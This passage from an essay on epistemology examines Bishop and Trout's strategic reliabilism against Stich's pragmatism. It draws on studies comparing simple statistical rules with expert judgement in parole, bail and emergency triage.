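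The second part of the theory weighs the benefits of a reasoning strategy against the effort it takes. Since nobody knows how to measure that effort directly, Bishop and Trout use the time it takes to learn and apply the strategy. If a rule takes five hours to learn and saves six minutes per problem, it has saved as much time as it took to learn after 50 problems. This resembles resource-rational analysis, except that the benefits are true beliefs instead of whatever the person values.

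The third part is significance, because true beliefs about trivial matters are not worth much effort. The philosopher Ram Neta had suggested a theory on which excellent reasoning is just reliable reasoning. Bishop and Trout reply with the example of a man who thinks constantly, and very reliably, about the distance between his shoelaces, while he falls down stairs and forgets to eat. On Neta's theory, he reasons as well as someone who works out, equally reliably, how to prevent a nuclear war. Bishop and Trout admit that some philosophers would accept this conclusion.

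Bishop and Trout want their theory to produce advice, and one of their examples is about planning. People often estimate how long a project will take by imagining the steps and adding up the times. They leave out mishaps because each one is unlikely. But if moving house involves ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten will is about 35%. Bishop and Trout recommend starting with how long similar projects took, then adjusting for anything unusual about this one. The method is quick, and it is also useful for much bigger projects like the Sydney Opera House, which took ten years longer than its planners expected.

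### Whose problems matter?

Goldman worried that the emphasis on significance would favour welcome conclusions. Bishop and Trout answer that significance belongs to problems, not to answers. Whether a lump is cancerous is an important question whichever answer is true. Once people take up a problem, they should reason about it as reliably as their resources allow, so the theory does not permit them to believe what they like.

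The user's values could still determine which problems are significant. Bishop and Trout think there are objective reasons to tackle some problems before others, but say they don't need to take a firm view and that others may prefer a pragmatic account. The choice matters more than this suggests. If significance depends on what people value, two people with the same abilities and surroundings may need different strategies, as they may on Stich's account. If significance is objective, a problem could be significant for someone who has no interest in it. She could reasonably ask why she should work on it, and any answer that appealed to what she wants would make significance depend on her values again.

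Values also matter when one kind of mistake is worse than another. In the medical test example, the rule of always assuming a false alarm is the more reliable of the two simple rules, but it is much more harmful by Ana's values. Bishop and Trout would teach her to work out her real chance of being ill and decide from there, which is good advice for anyone who can follow it. If she can't, they have to either recommend the harmful rule or count a missed illness as worse than a false alarm. It is hard to see how they could decide how much worse without asking what people care about.

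### Simple rules against experts

Much of the evidence for strategic reliabilism comes from comparisons between experts and simple statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early one from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess chose 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for each one in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

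Burgess also compared a version of this rule with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists. The rule's predictions that a man would keep to the terms of his parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions that a man would break them were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The rule also gave an answer for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists were uncertain about some.

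In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like this in a book and concluded that, for such questions, statistical prediction was at least as good as expert judgement. William Grove and four colleagues published the main meta-analysis in 2000. They combined 136 studies in which experts and mechanical methods, such as formulas, made predictions about people's health or behaviour. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were in 6% to 16%. Experience didn't help the experts much, and they did relatively worse when the information included clinical interviews.

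Recht argues that rules win these contests almost by definition, because researchers score them on average results. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 80 of them will keep to their parole. A rule that predicts success for everyone is right 80 times. An expert who expects 20 failures but can't tell which men will fail is right only 68 times on average, because

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68.

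The expert can beat the rule only by knowing something that isn't in the records. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% figure. The danger is that experts will also override the rule when they have no such good reason.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, final version 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well judges spot real exceptions. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. For each defendant, the judges saw a recommendation to release or detain and a risk score based on points for factors such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

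Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if the judge had released them. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone. They then compared each judge's results with those the court would have had if it had used the score alone to release the same proportion of defendants.

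On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the score, and almost 70% would have done better by flipping a coin when they departed from it. The other 10% did better than the score. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

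In some settings experts do as well as a simple score. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) compared nurses' first judgements of urgency with five scores based mainly on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, using data from 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. The nurses predicted who would die or need intensive care within 24 hours about as well as the best score, and better than the other four. The nurses put 15,058 patients in the most urgent group, including 2,521 of the 4,238 who died or went into intensive care. To catch about as many with the best score, the hospital would have had to flag roughly 24,000 patients.

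The nurses could see and talk to the patients, so they had more information than the scores used. Their ratings may also have influenced who got an intensive care bed. The 2024 review *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* bases the conclusion in its title on 41 medical studies, but it rates 39 of them as having a high risk of bias. Grove's result therefore remains a good reason to try a simple rule, but not to assume that it will beat experienced people who have information the rule doesn't use.

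None of this research supports truth over usefulness as the final standard, because a statistical rule can be fitted to any result that we can score. In Recht's mathematics, a prediction can be scored by whether it is right or by how much harm results from acting on it. A court that thinks a needless week in jail is much worse than a missed hearing can require a higher predicted risk before it detains someone. The research does support fixed rules over unaided judgement in many settings, but a pragmatist can use fixed rules too.

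### Aiming at truth for the sake of something else

Bishop and Trout's Aristotelian Principle is that people who reason better tend to get better results in the long run. When Stich reviewed their book, he asked why they didn't define good reasoning by its results, given studies in which patients with HIV seemed to benefit from unrealistic hopes. They reply that the principle is a generalisation about the world and can have exceptions. A comforting false belief may come from bad reasoning and still be worth having, because a person's well-being can matter more than how well they reason.

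Two of their reasons for keeping truth as the standard are practical. The first is that people value such different things that it is easier to say which strategies are reliable than which are useful. A textbook can explain how to interpret a medical test without knowing what its readers want from life. The second is that people and institutions already judge beliefs by the evidence for them, and would find it very hard to switch to judging them by their benefits. A third reason is that truth explains why most useful beliefs are useful. For example, buildings stand up better when engineers are right about the strength of their materials.

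Both practical reasons are good, but a pragmatist can accept them. If we should prefer a truth-based theory because its advice works better, we are judging theories by their results.

In 2009 Bishop made this kind of argument openly. He called Stich's arguments against the value of truth powerful and said that he didn't want to challenge them. Stich quotes his case at length, and it goes roughly like this:

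1. People tend to value true beliefs, even when they would be better off without them.
2. A theory of good reasoning has to allow for human limitations, as Stich himself insists, and this attraction to truth is one of them.
3. A "direct" strategy, which tells people to reason in whatever way gets them what they value, may therefore ask too much of them.
4. An "indirect" strategy, which tells them to aim at truth but leaves some room for useful false beliefs, may get them more of what they value.

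Bishop compares truth to the prodigal son, whose father embraces him without thinking that he deserves it.

Ethics has a similar idea. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right action is the one with the best results, may still decide always to keep promises instead of calculating the results each time. Calculating takes time, and people who want to get out of a promise tend to exaggerate the benefits of breaking it. Friends also can't rely on someone who might recalculate at any moment. The results justify the rule, but the person following it thinks about the promise rather than the results.

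Beliefs can work the same way. Suppose Maya runs a restaurant and receives 100 well-founded complaints. Believing a complaint lowers her happiness by 1 unit. In 80 cases she can't do anything about the problem, so she would be happier if she thought the customer was wrong. In each of the other 20, she can fix the problem if she believes the complaint, but loses 10 units if she doesn't believe it.

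Maya could believe every well-founded complaint, or she could decide case by case which ones it would be better not to believe. Suppose she decides case by case and correctly dismisses 72 of the 80 complaints she can do nothing about. But she would like to dismiss the other 20 too, and talks herself into dismissing 10 of them.

| Policy | Complaints believed | Fixable problems ignored | Happiness lost |
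|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every well-founded complaint | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Decide case by case, without mistakes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Decide case by case, with Maya's mistakes | 18 | 10 | 118 |

Maya makes the right choice in 82 cases out of 100 and still does worse than if she had believed the truth every time. With these numbers, deciding case by case is better only if she wrongly dismisses fewer than 8 of the 20 fixable complaints. The bail judges also had trouble recognising exceptions when they departed from the score, although they were trying to predict accurately, not to find useful false beliefs. Psychiatrists in a study by van Dee (2025) similarly struggled to tell when to rely on a machine-learning model that showed some potential to help them with difficult cases.

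The example doesn't refute Stich, because he assesses strategies, not single beliefs. By his own calculation, "believe every well-founded complaint" would rank above Maya's attempts to pick and choose. A third strategy might rank above both. If most of the complaints she can't act on are about the noisy street, she could ask a waiter to throw those away before she sees them. This would be a fixed rule, chosen for its results, and it wouldn't require her to believe anything false.

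So the direct and indirect approaches differ less in which strategies they favour than in what people following them are supposed to think about. Stich sees nothing paradoxical in the indirect approach. He accepts that it would be better on pragmatic grounds if the direct approach were impossible or too difficult to follow, but he doubts that it is.

### How strong is the attraction to truth?

Stich distinguishes three things Bishop might mean. The first is that philosophers find it hard to recommend a strategy if they believe another would produce more true beliefs. Stich finds it easy, and notes that Bishop and Trout had criticised L. Jonathan Cohen for doing much the same. The second is that ordinary people can't adopt a strategy that leads them to form beliefs they take to be false. The third is that philosophers shouldn't recommend such strategies, because people can't adopt them. Stich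 thinks Bishop most likely means the second and third together.

Stich has two objections. Bishop usually cites good studies for his claims about psychology, but he cites none for this one, and Stich doesn't know of any. Stich also thinks Bishop needs a different claim, that people would still be attracted to truth once they accepted Stich's account of what it is. Bishop expects that they would, but Stich replies that it is very hard to predict what people would value in circumstances so different from any we have observed.

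The first objection succeeds against the claim that the attraction is irresistible. People do adopt strategies that they expect to mislead them, even though hardly anyone can believe something while thinking it false. Some set their watches five minutes fast to avoid being late, which works as long as they don't correct for it. Others avoid reading reviews of their own books. But Bishop's argument doesn't require the attraction to be irresistible. It would work if people were merely better at judging whether a belief is true than whether holding it would do them good. That is plausible, since people have had far more practice at judging truth and can often check their answers, but it too needs evidence.

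Stich's second objection is weaker when we want advice for people as they are now. Most of them have never heard of interpretation functions, and Stich remarks that most commentators refuse to take his arguments about truth seriously. What pupils would value if they accepted Stich's philosophy hardly matters to a school deciding how to teach them to reason. The objection matters for the few people who accept his account, including Bishop.

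A randomised trial could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit people recently diagnosed with diabetes and ask how much they value things such as avoiding complications and not having to worry. One group would learn to ask how likely each belief about their illness is to be true. A second would learn to ask how much each belief would help them get what they want. A third would learn fixed rules the researchers had chosen for their results, such as "check your blood sugar before meals, but don't read about rare complications". A year later, the researchers would compare how well the groups were doing by the participants' own values. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

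If the first group did best, Bishop would have the evidence he lacks. If the second did best, people would be better at pursuing useful beliefs directly than he thinks. If the third did best, that would favour choosing rules by their results, without asking people either to pursue truth or to calculate benefits. To test Stich's other objection, the researchers could give a random half of each group a course on his account of truth, then see whether it made people care less about having true beliefs and whether it made the first group's training less effective. They would need to compare everyone who took the course with everyone who didn't, because the people it convinced might have been unusual to begin with.

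Kornblith's defence of truth doesn't depend on the result of such a trial. He argues that anyone who wants anything needs true beliefs about how to get it. If he is right, even a person who felt no attraction to truth would have a reason to keep it as the standard, whereas Bishop's argument would give that person none.

But Kornblith's argument is strongest for beliefs that guide choices. It gives Maya a reason to believe the complaints she can do something about, and much less reason to believe the others. Bishop's approach can also give her a reason to believe the others, if she is bad enough at telling which complaints she can do something about. That ability varies from person to person and from subject to subject.
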